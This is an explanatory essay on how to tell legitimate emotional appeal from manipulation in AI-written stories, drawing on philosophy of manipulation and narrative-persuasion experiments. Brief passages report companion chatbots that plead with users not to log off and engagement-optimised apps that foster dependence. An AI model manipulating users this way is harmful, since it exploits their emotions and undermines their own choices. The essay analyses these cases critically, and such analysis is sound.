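# Telling Legitimate Emotional Appeal from Manipulation in AI-Written Stories

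## Stories, feelings and manipulation: what has to be judged

People use stories to persuade as well as to entertain, and many persuasive stories work by stirring emotion. Large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write such stories on request. A user may ask for a ghost story, a charity for a fundraising letter about one sick child, or a health agency for a short drama about vaccination. Any of these texts may make readers sad, frightened or hopeful, and some will change readers' opinions or lead them to donate money. Philosophers, psychologists and AI developers disagree about when such a text moves people fairly and when it manipulates them.

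Strong emotion does not settle whether a story is manipulative. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) against American slavery, and in its closing pages she addresses her readers directly and appeals to how the mothers of the free states ought to have felt. *Pages from the Antisemitic Children's Book The Poisonous Mushroom*, from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, describes a book that the publishers of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* released in 1938 to teach children that Jews were a threat to Germany. A famine appeal may follow one hungry child through a bad week. All three stories give the reader someone to protect and something to dread, so we could not tell them apart by listing their emotional devices.

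*Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) shows that the same appeal to fear can be sound or fallacious depending on the facts. The appeal has the form "X is something to fear, so do Y to prevent X." It is sound when X is death and Y is giving up smoking, but it is a fallacy when X is autism and Y is refusing vaccines, because vaccines do not cause autism. Facts do not settle every case, though. Most people would be troubled by a true story about a dead child sent to a newly bereaved parent to sell life insurance, while hardly anyone is troubled by a novel in which nothing is true.

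### The terms

A narrative is an account of connected events that happen to characters, whether true or invented. An argument sets out a claim with the reasons and evidence for it. Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, writes that scholars traced this contrast back to Aristotle's *logos* (logic and reason) and *pathos* (emotion, poetry and stories), and for a long time equated persuasion with argument. Research in recent decades has overturned that view by showing that stories change beliefs too. One proposed reason, given in *Web-Based Behavioral Intervention Utilizing Narrative Persuasion for HIV Prevention* (2021), is that a story carries its message through events and characters, which leaves the reader fewer explicit claims to object to.

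An emotional appeal tries to get people to do something by evoking a particular emotion. *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication and Emotional Appeals* (2024) lists hope, humour, fear, anger, guilt and nurturance among the appeals used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Narrative and emotional appeal often occur together, but not always. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is an emotional appeal without a narrative, and a police report is a narrative with hardly any emotional appeal.

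Persuasion means any deliberate attempt to change beliefs, feelings or actions by communication, without force. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that some writers count threats as persuasion, while others reserve the word for reasoned argument. Rational persuasion works through reasons and evidence that the audience can examine. Coercion works through force, or through threats that leave no reasonable choice.

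Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor fair persuasion, and the dispute is about what "fair" requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) gives good reasons not to count everything other than reasoned argument and coercion as manipulation. That definition would include dressing up for a job interview and asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of an unkind act. Widening "reason" to include emotional appeals would leave open which emotional appeals qualify. Philosophers have variously defined manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and some doubt that any definition can work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise call the line between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues illustrate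 the difficulty with a fitness coach who may cite well-proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same conversation. A story can be just as mixed, which is a reason to judge its devices one at a time.

The encyclopedia also treats what counts as manipulation and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. This matters for fiction because the entry names "playing on the emotions in drama" as a kind of manipulation that may not be wrong. Someone who calls a film manipulative may be criticizing its sentimental music without claiming that the film does anything unethical.

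*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm in the process, when an influence undermines a person's capacity to deliberate, from harm in the outcome, when the person ends up worse off. Either can occur alone. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Conversely, a dishonest sad story may persuade a smoker to quit. The outcome alone therefore does not show whether a story was manipulative.

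### Who asks, who reads, and what they expect

What readers have agreed to depends on what they think they are reading, and often on whether they asked for it. The commissioner is the person or organization that asks the assistant for a text, and the reader is the person the text is meant to move. Four situations differ on these points.

| Situation | Commissioner | Reader | What the reader expects |
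|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction for its own sake | Often the reader; otherwise an author or publisher | The commissioner, or an audience for fiction | To feel something about invented events |
| Persuasive fiction | A body with a view to spread or a habit to change | Someone else | A story, perhaps with no idea of its purpose |
| Open advocacy that uses a story | A charity, campaign or seller | A possible donor, voter or customer | An attempt to win them over, with honest facts |
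| Interactive fiction | The user, inside a product that a company designed | The same user | A character who plays along and answers back |

Fiction for its own sake makes up a large part of what at least some people ask of chatbots. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found requests for fiction in 34% of 573,453 English-language conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Their definition of fiction was broad and included roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. A few very heavy users account for most of these requests. When only one conversation per user is counted, the share drops to 7.1%. In many of these chats, the person who requests the story also seems to be its audience, whom the paper calls a "solipsistic reader-writer", although Gupta and colleagues could not tell whether users shared their stories.

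A reader who asks for a sad story has agreed to feel sad, but has not obviously agreed to pick up beliefs from it. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) point out in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* that stories made mainly to entertain often contain implicit arguments about the social questions they portray.

In persuasive fiction, the argument comes before the story. *Narrative influence on support of a public policy* (2024), a study of nuclear power in the Netherlands, turned persuasive arguments into plot by making features of the technology crucial to what the characters could do. Readers imagine the world of such a story instead of mostly asking whether its claims are true, as they would with a pamphlet. The HIV-prevention project did something similar for a health purpose that few would object to. *The Poisonous Mushroom* belongs in the same row of the table. This is the situation in which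 readers may know least about what someone wants from them, however worthy the cause.

Open advocacy at least shows its purpose. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested AI-written letters, set in the future, that were meant to encourage American parents to take climate action. Nobody could mistake such a letter for testimony. The letters increased empathic engagement but produced no consistent change in behaviour, an early sign that moving readers may not persuade them. A text can also shift from one situation to another, as when Stowe tells a story for forty-four chapters and in the forty-fifth directly asks the public whether it can stay silent about slavery.

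In interactive fiction, the characters speak directly to the reader. A jilted lover in a printed novel pleads with another character, but in a chat the words "don't go yet" reach the user, possibly just as the user is about to close the app. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that conversation carries its own risks because the system can adjust its approach to each reply and, over a long exchange, can shift a person in steps too small to notice. The user nominally commissions the story, but the company behind the product has its own interests. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have attracted tens of millions of users, and that in multiple studies products optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence.

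### What a language model adds

Human writers have long worked in all four situations, and the most obvious change with AI is the price. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) puts the cost of generating 100,000 words, roughly a novel, at $3. With fine-tuning (further training, here on the complete works of one author), the median cost was $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the trained writers in the study would charge. Neither figure includes the human labour of turning raw output into a publishable book.

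AI-written prose can be good enough to compete with that of skilled human writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had writers from leading American creative writing programmes and several AI models imitate famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, and readers compared the excerpts without knowing which were AI-written. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human excerpts. After fine-tuning, the predicted rate of choosing the AI excerpt as better written was 58% for experts and 70% for college-educated general readers. The models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, several generations old by late 2026, so these figures are better treated as a minimum for current models.

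Bengio and colleagues observe that getting a text in front of people often costs more than producing it, so cheaper writing alone does not make influence cheap. The saving matters most to those who already have an audience, such as a charity with a mailing list or an app that has the user's attention.

AI tools can also produce many versions of the same text. One user in the conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied came back more than thirty times to a story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington, changing details such as a scarf or a school. This is play for a private reader, but a charity could use the same tool to produce fifty versions of a letter and keep whichever raises the most money. That letter might succeed because of a false sense of urgency that nobody at the charity consciously chose, which is a difficulty for any account of manipulation that depends on someone's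 intention.

The model also has no life experience to draw on. Stowe assures readers in her last chapter, *Concluding Remarks*, that the incidents in her novel are largely authentic and that she or her friends witnessed many of them. A model can write the same assurance, but it has witnessed nothing. How much this matters is open to argument. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who discovered that they had preferred AI prose began to value writing for the human experience of creating it. That looks partly like a defence against unwelcome news, and novelists have always invented lives they never led. The lack of experience matters most when readers take a story as testimony. In such cases, the person commissioning the story can partly make up for it by supplying a real case and taking responsibility for its accuracy.

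### How experiments measure influence

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees what. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude, which were shown under a human author's name, under Claude's name or with no name. The text stayed the same, so a difference in ratings larger than chance would explain must come from the label. Researchers who preregister a study file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a flattering pattern. Chakrabarty and colleagues preregistered their test and list where they departed from the plan.

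Studies usually report attitude change in points on a scale from 0 to 100, often called percentage points. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) measured 7,996 readers' stances on political propositions before and after they read a paragraph, with some off-topic paragraphs serving as a control. If story readers move on average from 50 to 58 while control readers move from 50 to 51, the effect of the story is 7 points. That average could come from everyone shifting slightly or a few people shifting a lot.

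Measuring people's beliefs before they see a story helps show whether the story changed them. Nera and colleagues showed people an episode of *The X-Files* about a global conspiracy, questioning one group before it and another after, and found no increase in conspiracy beliefs. Adornetti objects that the groups may have differed from the start. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, and questioning everyone both before and after the episode shows whether it has done so.

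A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together. If absorption in a story and agreement with it correlate at 0.3, differences in absorption predict only 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in agreement. Adornetti cites several studies in which more absorbed readers agreed more with the story. On its own, this link doesn't show whether absorption produced the agreement or whether people become absorbed more easily in stories they already agree with.

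An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and 1 means no difference. If 50 of 100 story readers sign a petition (odds of 1) and 25 of 100 control readers do (odds of one third), the odds ratio is 3, although story readers are only twice as likely to sign.

The meaning of an odds ratio depends on what the comparison group received. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 10,101 people either to talk with an AI model that argued for one side or to read cards that also favoured one side. An odds ratio of 1 in their study would mean that the conversation did no better than the cards, which may themselves have persuaded people. Large ratios can also mislead. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.16 in favour of fine-tuned AI among expert readers judging faithfulness to an author's style, which corresponds to the experts choosing the AI excerpt about 74% of the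 time.

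## Choosing a test for manipulation

An experiment can show that a story changed its readers' minds, but to say whether the change was fair, we also need a test for manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several tests, which give different results even for familiar cases. To compare them, suppose that a road-safety campaign wants readers to stop using their phones while driving. It asks an AI assistant for a short story about Dan, a young driver who glances at a text message and kills a cyclist. The story is frightening and sad, and it contains no facts that an adult reader does not already know.

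### Bypassing reason

Many people would say that manipulation works by bypassing a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where an unnoticed message to drink Coke changes viewers' behaviour without any thought on their part. Taken literally, this test would count a story as manipulative only if it worked without the reader deliberating at all. Dan's story would not count, because readers have to follow the events, work out what Dan is thinking and compare him with themselves.

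Obvious manipulators also pass this test. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, the soldier Iago sets out to destroy his general, Othello, by convincing him that his wife, Desdemona, is having an affair with the officer Cassio. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes how Iago drops hints until Othello treats a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of adultery. Enraged, Othello murders Desdemona. He reasons throughout, but from evidence that Iago arranged for him. A test that doesn't count Iago's scheme as manipulation defines manipulation too narrowly.

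A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. Dan's story fails this test because it stirs feelings and adds no information. But graphic smoking warnings that tell smokers nothing new also fail, as do appeals to the Golden Rule, such as asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end. The encyclopedia gives both as examples of influence that is hard to regard as manipulative.

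One repair is to count emotion as part of reason. Fear can be a way of taking a danger seriously. Someone who feels nothing as a lorry bears down on them is responding worse than someone who is afraid, and a smoker may know the statistics for years before a photograph makes them matter. On this broader view, an appeal to emotion can be rational persuasion, so the smoking warnings, the Golden Rule and Dan's story all count as fair. But so does Iago's appeal to Othello's jealousy, unless we can say what was wrong with that jealousy in particular. As the encyclopedia notes, the repair makes room for legitimate emotional appeals but gives us no way to identify them.

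Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, gives a reason to doubt that any version of this test can work. He writes that argument and other kinds of influence are so interwoven that they are often two aspects of the same thing. In fiction, a sentence about how far Dan's car travels while he reads two words both reminds readers of a fact about driving and makes them dread the next line.

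*Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation more loosely, as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. For a story, we would ask whether readers still have room to think the matter over, which depends partly on whether people raise fewer objections to a story when they are absorbed in it. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) objects to a similar, earlier definition by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, because plenty of harmless influence isn't meant to engage people's deliberation.

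### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about digital technology, define manipulation as hidden influence. The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily notice it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. Klenk rejects this definition but grants that it matches what many people mean by "manipulation" and separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open.

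Dan's story passes this test if it appears under the campaign's name. It might fail if a magazine printed it unchanged as ordinary fiction without saying who paid for it.

The difficulty comes from manipulation that everyone can see. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father does not want his daughter to visit New York. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, though she may know exactly what he is doing. A fundraising letter that ended "If you put this down, you have chosen to let her die" would be an equally obvious attempt to make the reader feel guilty.

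Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it, however the manipulator behaved. The same story would then manipulate a trusting reader but not a suspicious one. He also worries that this view would encourage policies that teach the public to spot tricks, which is often politically easier than restraining the people who use them.

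Some philosophers reply that only the intention has to be hidden. This view fits persuasive fiction with an unnamed sponsor quite well, but the encyclopedia points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing.

### Trickery and faulty states of mind

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against what the person would otherwise have chosen. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, presents the Daisy advertisement, from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign against Barry Goldwater, as a difficulty. In the advertisement, a young child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb goes off, and a narrator hints that nuclear war would be likely with Goldwater in power. People often call it a classic case of political manipulation, yet Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Whether he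 is right seems to depend on how likely Goldwater was to start a war.

Noggle's own account, from 1996, covers more than deception. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on their situation. Desires should follow what the person thinks they have most reason to do. An emotion should rest on true beliefs, be of the right kind, and draw attention to things in proportion to their relevance. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. By this test, a story is manipulative if a reader who responds as the writer hopes will believe something false, feel something the facts do not warrant, or dwell on something irrelevant.

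This explains what Iago does wrong. Othello's jealousy would be fitting if Desdemona were unfaithful, but she is not. It also covers a subtler case from Noggle, in which Jack's partner Jill is afraid of losing her job. While they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the possible lay-offs so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Jill's fear is reasonable and Jack has told no lie, but the lay-offs have no bearing on the holidays. The true story of a dead child, sent to a bereaved parent with an offer of life insurance, may be objectionable for a similar reason, because the parent's grief has little bearing on whether the policy is good.

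Other emotional appeals are fair by this test. In another of Noggle's examples, someone vividly describes the plight of starving children in Rwanda, hoping to make a listener sad enough to give their suffering its proper moral weight. Smoking warnings are fair for the same reason, since they make smokers attend to a danger that is real and relevant. Dan's story is fair too, as long as it does not make a single glance at a phone seem certain to kill.

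Noggle considers whether the standard should be objective, the target's own or the sender's, and he chooses the sender's. He points out that lying works the same way, since a liar asserts what he himself does not believe. He also argues that it makes little sense to forbid manipulation if people cannot tell when they are doing it. By this standard, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not a manipulator, although Noggle adds that such a person may be worse than one. The same would hold for the publishers of *The Poisonous Mushroom* if they believed what they printed.

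According to the encyclopedia, Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, while Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. The objective standard has a practical advantage for AI-written stories, because a reviewer can check a draft against the facts without knowing what anyone believed. It also implies that an honest mistake can make a text manipulative, which sounds odd as an accusation against a person but is a good reason to revise a draft.

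Two views similar to Noggle's differ from it in emphasis. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill adds that the faulty belief, desire or emotion is typically not in the target's interest. That condition would make it harder to condemn a dishonest story that got a smoker to quit.

None of these versions deals easily with nagging or peer pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who hates drinking but drinks with his housemates to keep his cheap room in a hard-drinking fraternity house. Taylor may have no false beliefs about his housemates or the rent. Similarly, a companion chatbot can ask a user for the tenth time not to log off without lying.

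### Pressure

Writing about medical consent in 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because saying no would upset the doctor. The patient is still unconvinced and could refuse, but it would be awkward. They place manipulation in this middle ground between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion.

The corresponding test for a story is whether the text makes refusal unpleasant but gives no reason to agree. Most of Dan's story puts no pressure on readers. A last line would pressure them if it said that anyone who closes the page without signing a pledge never cared about the cyclist, because it would shame readers who don't sign. Printed stories have few ways to do this, whereas a character in interactive fiction can sulk, plead or threaten to end the friendship.

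Iago is the awkward case for this account because he tricks Othello and hardly pressures him. Most defenders of pressure accounts accept this and hold only that some manipulation is pressure. We could define manipulation as trickery or pressure, but that would not explain why we use one word for both. Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed the Mistake Account as an explanation in 2025. He argues that pressure works when the target chooses akratically, or against their own better judgement. On his account, trickery leads people into mistakes in what they think and feel, and pressure leads them into mistakes in what they choose. This may not convince everyone, because Taylor might correctly judge that the room is worth a few unpleasant evenings. A writer can still ask whether a reader who gave in to a passage would later regard that as a mistake.

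Massimo Renzo, also in 2025, argued that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. Falling short includes doing the right thing for the wrong reason, so the dishonest story that got a smoker to quit would still be manipulation. One objection to such accounts is that there are many kinds of reason, and a story can help people respond to some while hindering their response to others. A novella that persuaded someone to give away half their savings might show them a strong moral reason to give and obscure a prudential reason not to.

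### Good reasons used as levers

A text can give readers true beliefs, fitting emotions and good reasons, and still be part of a manipulation. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines someone who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To earn the victim's trust, the would-be liar spends those months giving sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. The victim had good reason to take the advice, but could still reasonably feel manipulated after reading the liar's journal. Gorin also describes a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues a climate policy that most of her voters oppose.

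Klenk gives the example of a politician who makes sexist remarks because he expects the opposition's anger to help his cause. The anger is reasonable, but he still exploits it. Someone could do the same with a story by accurately reporting a real injustice to start a quarrel that benefits the story's sponsor.

Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Manipulators use whatever works, which is sometimes a good reason. Klenk's 2021 account replaces deliberate failure with carelessness. A person manipulates someone by using a method to make them do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reason for it. Applying this to a story means asking why the writer chose each device. Suppose the cyclist in Dan's story has a young daughter. If the writer included her to remind readers that road deaths leave families behind,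 the detail reveals a reason. If the writer included her only because versions with a daughter collect more signatures, then on Klenk's account the writer is manipulating readers, even though the words are the same.

The definition is very broad. It seems to cover a horror writer who wants only to frighten people, and parents who use whatever works to get a toddler dressed. Klenk accepts the example of parents and suspects that manipulation, in his sense, is often permissible. His position is consistent, but it means we can't decide whether to object to a story just by establishing that it is manipulative.

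### A concept without a sharp boundary

Shlomo Cohen concluded in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025) that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits every case of manipulation. He treats it as a cluster concept, whose cases resemble clear examples more or less strongly. The central idea is the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor is more apt when an influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects the target does not want, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. Intention and "getting into the target's head" also count.

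Considering what readers expect helps with fiction, because someone who opens a ghost story expects the writer to frighten them, while someone who opens a letter about house insurance does not. But a cluster concept doesn't settle borderline cases, and somebody has to decide whether Dan's story goes out. For applied ethics, Barnhill advises worrying less about the definition, identifying the specific feature that prompts the charge of manipulation, and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem.

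Others are still looking for exact conditions. In 2024, Dowding and Oprea proposed two, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, along with a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. A writer could use a similar test by imagining a note that explains why each scene is there, then asking whether readers would still be willing to go along with the story. Readers of Dan's story probably would, but Othello would not go along with Iago if he knew what Iago was doing.

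### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Most of these accounts describe a person with an aim, but the most effective passage in an AI-written story may have no such person behind it. For example, the most profitable of the charity's fifty versions of its letter might contain a false deadline that nobody there thought of. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which an algorithm tests content and notifications and selects those that increase purchases or engagement.

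Even among people, manipulation does not require a clear intention. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough for a person to want to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, though not consciously.

One answer is that manipulation requires no intention. The charity's letter is then manipulative because of its effect on readers, but so is a letter in which a typing error changed "next month" to "tonight". The opposite answer is that manipulation always requires intention. The charity's letter is then manipulative if a copywriter invented the deadline but not if the software did, even though readers see the same words. According to the encyclopedia's entry, many people will find both answers unappealing.

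Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that machines manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm writes of "manipulation-like" influence. Either description may fit the charity's letter, but it would still be unclear whether the letter is as objectionable as one that a person wrote to deceive.

Klenk's account applies more directly. A process that keeps letters only because they raise money takes no account of whether they reveal reasons to give, and this is true even if the software has no mind. A related proposal is to ask whether the system's designers took enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. When an AI system writes stories to order, we should ask the same about whoever commissioned them. The charity did not invent the false deadline, but it chose donations as its only measure of success and posted the letter without checking it. Carelessness and negligence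 seem the most useful of these answers because they identify something a person could have done differently.

Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy exclude appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share. If language models feel nothing, they could never meet this condition themselves. Speechwriters may also fail to meet it, since they may be indifferent to the causes they write for. In both cases, it seems reasonable to ask instead whether the person who puts their name to the text shares the emotion.

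### When manipulation is wrong

Calling a story manipulative usually implies criticism, but few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong overall. The encyclopedia describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Some philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong to some extent (*pro tanto*), although saving lives can outweigh the wrong. Others hold that it is only presumptively wrong (*prima facie*), and that some circumstances cancel the presumption, leaving no wrong to outweigh. Baron has defended a combination of these views, in which circumstances sometimes cancel the presumption and other considerations can outweigh the wrong when they do not.

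On the combined view, playing on the emotions in drama can be entirely free of wrong because the setting cancels the presumption that it is wrong, as it does for a feint in football. In *Othello*, Iago plays on Othello's emotions and Shakespeare plays on the audience's, but only Iago wrongs anyone. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. That would explain the difference, since audiences go to a tragedy wanting it to move them, while Othello trusts Iago as a friend. If she is right, the exemption for drama covers what audiences came for. It would then cover grief for Desdemona more easily than new beliefs about real wives, and it would give little protection to a campaign whose readers think they are getting only a story.

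There is less agreement about why manipulation is wrong when it is. Harm is part of the answer, since manipulation can cost people money or help keep them in abusive relationships. But hardly anyone thinks harm is the whole answer, because manipulation that benefits its target can still seem wrong.

A common alternative is that manipulation undermines autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life. The encyclopedia tests this view with the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to have supported her autonomy, yet it would have been better to find another way. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves its targets to make their own choices, and that much of it, including much of courtship, is benign or even valuable. Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that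 people who choose based on false information are less able to achieve their own ends, which is itself a loss of autonomy.

Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as things and are interested in reasons as what Mills calls "causal levers". If this meant that only unemotional argument respects people, we would have to condemn Dan's story and every smoking warning with a photograph. Renzo's version avoids that result. He thinks manipulators wrong people by using their capacity to act on reasons for the manipulator's own ends, as Iago does when he gets Othello to carry out the revenge for him.

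Cohen (2025) agrees in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* that manipulation treats people as if they were machines, but denies that this is necessarily disrespectful. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen also argues that manipulation is not even bad in itself, because it works as a "social lubricant" where argument would be useless or make matters worse. Putting a nervous guest at ease would be an example. He may well be right about the guest, but a mass mailing is harder to defend on the same grounds.

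Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. She therefore has to identify such a right in every clear case, which might be difficult with a story that plays on a reader's loneliness without lying, threatening or invading anyone's privacy. Her view still suggests that reviewers who call a story manipulative should be able to say what complaint a reader would have against the people who sent it.

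### Judging the text and judging the sender

A reviewer who has only a draft can apply some of these tests fairly well and others hardly at all.

| Test | What to look for in the draft | What else the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty states of mind, by an objective standard | The beliefs, emotions and focus of attention that it invites | The relevant facts, and something about the readers |
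| Faulty states of mind, by the sender's standard | Very little | What the sender thinks is true, relevant and fitting |
| Pressure | Threats, shaming and repeated pleas | In interactive fiction, what refusal costs the user |
| Hidden influence | Any mention of a sponsor or purpose | Who is behind the story, and how readers will come across it |
| Failure to track reasons, or carelessness | Devices with no bearing on the decision | How the writer or system chose between versions |
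| Cluster concept | Signs of exploited weakness or concealment | The sender's intentions and the readers' expectations |

Noggle recognised this problem with his own account in 1996. To decide whether Smith has manipulated Jones into anger, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concluded that it is better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to punish them for manipulation. A human writer can follow that advice, but an assistant writing for someone else can only ask about that person's intentions, and the person may not tell the truth.

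The best place to start when judging a draft is the objective version of the trickery test, together with the question about pressure. Together, they classify Iago's insinuations, the father's guilt trip and the charity's false deadline as manipulative, but not the smoking warnings. The reviewer also doesn't have to decide what a language model intends. A draft that fails either test needs changing, even if everyone involved meant well. Passing both doesn't rule out that the draft serves a dishonest scheme, as the sensible advice did in Gorin's example, and the reviewer would have to learn about the sender to find out.

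## Judging whether immersion in a story weakens reasoning

Readers absorbed in Dan's story may think less critically than usual, even though the story does not literally bypass reason. Psychologists have often tested for less critical thinking by checking whether absorbed readers raise fewer objections. On average they do, but the difference is small and has explanations other than weakened reasoning.

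### How absorption might change beliefs

The leading account is the transportation-imagery model of the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes narrative transportation as a state in which attention, imagery and feeling all focus on the events of a story. Someone deep in Dan's story stops noticing the room, pictures the road and the lit phone, and dreads what is coming. The reader also temporarily loses access to some real-world facts, including some that contradict the story. The metaphor comes from Richard Gerrig, who compared reading to a journey from which the traveller returns somewhat changed.

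In this state, readers should do less counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message while taking it in. Green and Brock draw on Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader has little wish to make that effort. Vivid imagery also makes the events feel more like personal experience, which can shape attitudes strongly. Readers grow attached to the characters and may then give more weight to what they believe and go through. Readers are therefore expected to shift towards story-consistent beliefs, which are beliefs about the real world that agree with what the story implies. After reading about Dan, someone might rate a quick glance at a phone as more dangerous than before.

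Green and Brock contrast transportation, or absorption in a story, with elaboration, in which people weigh a message's arguments against what they already know. Later research has softened this contrast. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, review evidence that attention rises and falls during a story, and that people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. Readers whose own experience contradicts the story may stop being absorbed and become more critical.

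### Measuring absorption

Researchers usually measure transportation with a questionnaire that people fill in after reading. Green and Brock's original version has 15 items, each rated from 1 to 7, so scores run from 15 to 105. Eleven items fit any story. They include "The narrative affected me emotionally," "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it," and "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative." Agreeing with the last of these lowers the score. The other four items ask how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or things in the story.

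None of the items measures whether readers noticed flaws in the story. One item even counts a kind of reasoning toward the score: "I found myself thinking of ways the narrative could have turned out differently." A reader who thinks that Dan could have left his phone in the glove compartment gets a higher transportation score for it, so a high score doesn't show that someone stopped thinking.

### Green and Brock's experiments

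Green and Brock used the same story, "Murder at the Mall", in their first three experiments. It is adapted from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die* and tells how a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The story states no opinion about psychiatric patients or crime in general, though readers could easily form one.

In the first experiment, 97 students read the story, answered questions about their beliefs and then rated how transported they had been. Green and Brock divided them at the median transportation score. The more transported group thought violence more likely (11.35 against 10.26 out of 16) and was more in favour of restricting patients' freedom (95.93 against 87.45 out of 120), although the second difference fell just short of statistical significance.

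To test whether people who already feared psychiatric patients simply found the story more gripping, Green and Brock asked another 50 people about their beliefs five to nine weeks before they read it. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how transported readers were, and the more transported readers changed their minds more about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just.

The second experiment, with 69 students, bears most directly on reasoning. At the end of the session, Green and Brock asked the students to go back over the story and circle any "false notes", meaning things that contradicted a fact or did not make sense, a task they named "Pinocchio circling". The more transported readers drew 4.13 circles on average, and the less transported readers drew 10.52.

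This could mean that absorption makes people less critical, but there are other possible explanations. Students drew anywhere from 0 to 48 circles, so in groups of about thirty, a few students who circled many passages could have raised the average considerably. Noticing false notes may also have made some readers less absorbed. The story was largely true, so a student who circled ten passages was not obviously reading better than one who circled four. Green and Brock note that the sample was too small to test whether a lack of objections explained the change in beliefs. Students who said they enjoyed thinking circled no more false notes than the others, which raises some doubt about whether the task measures careful thought.

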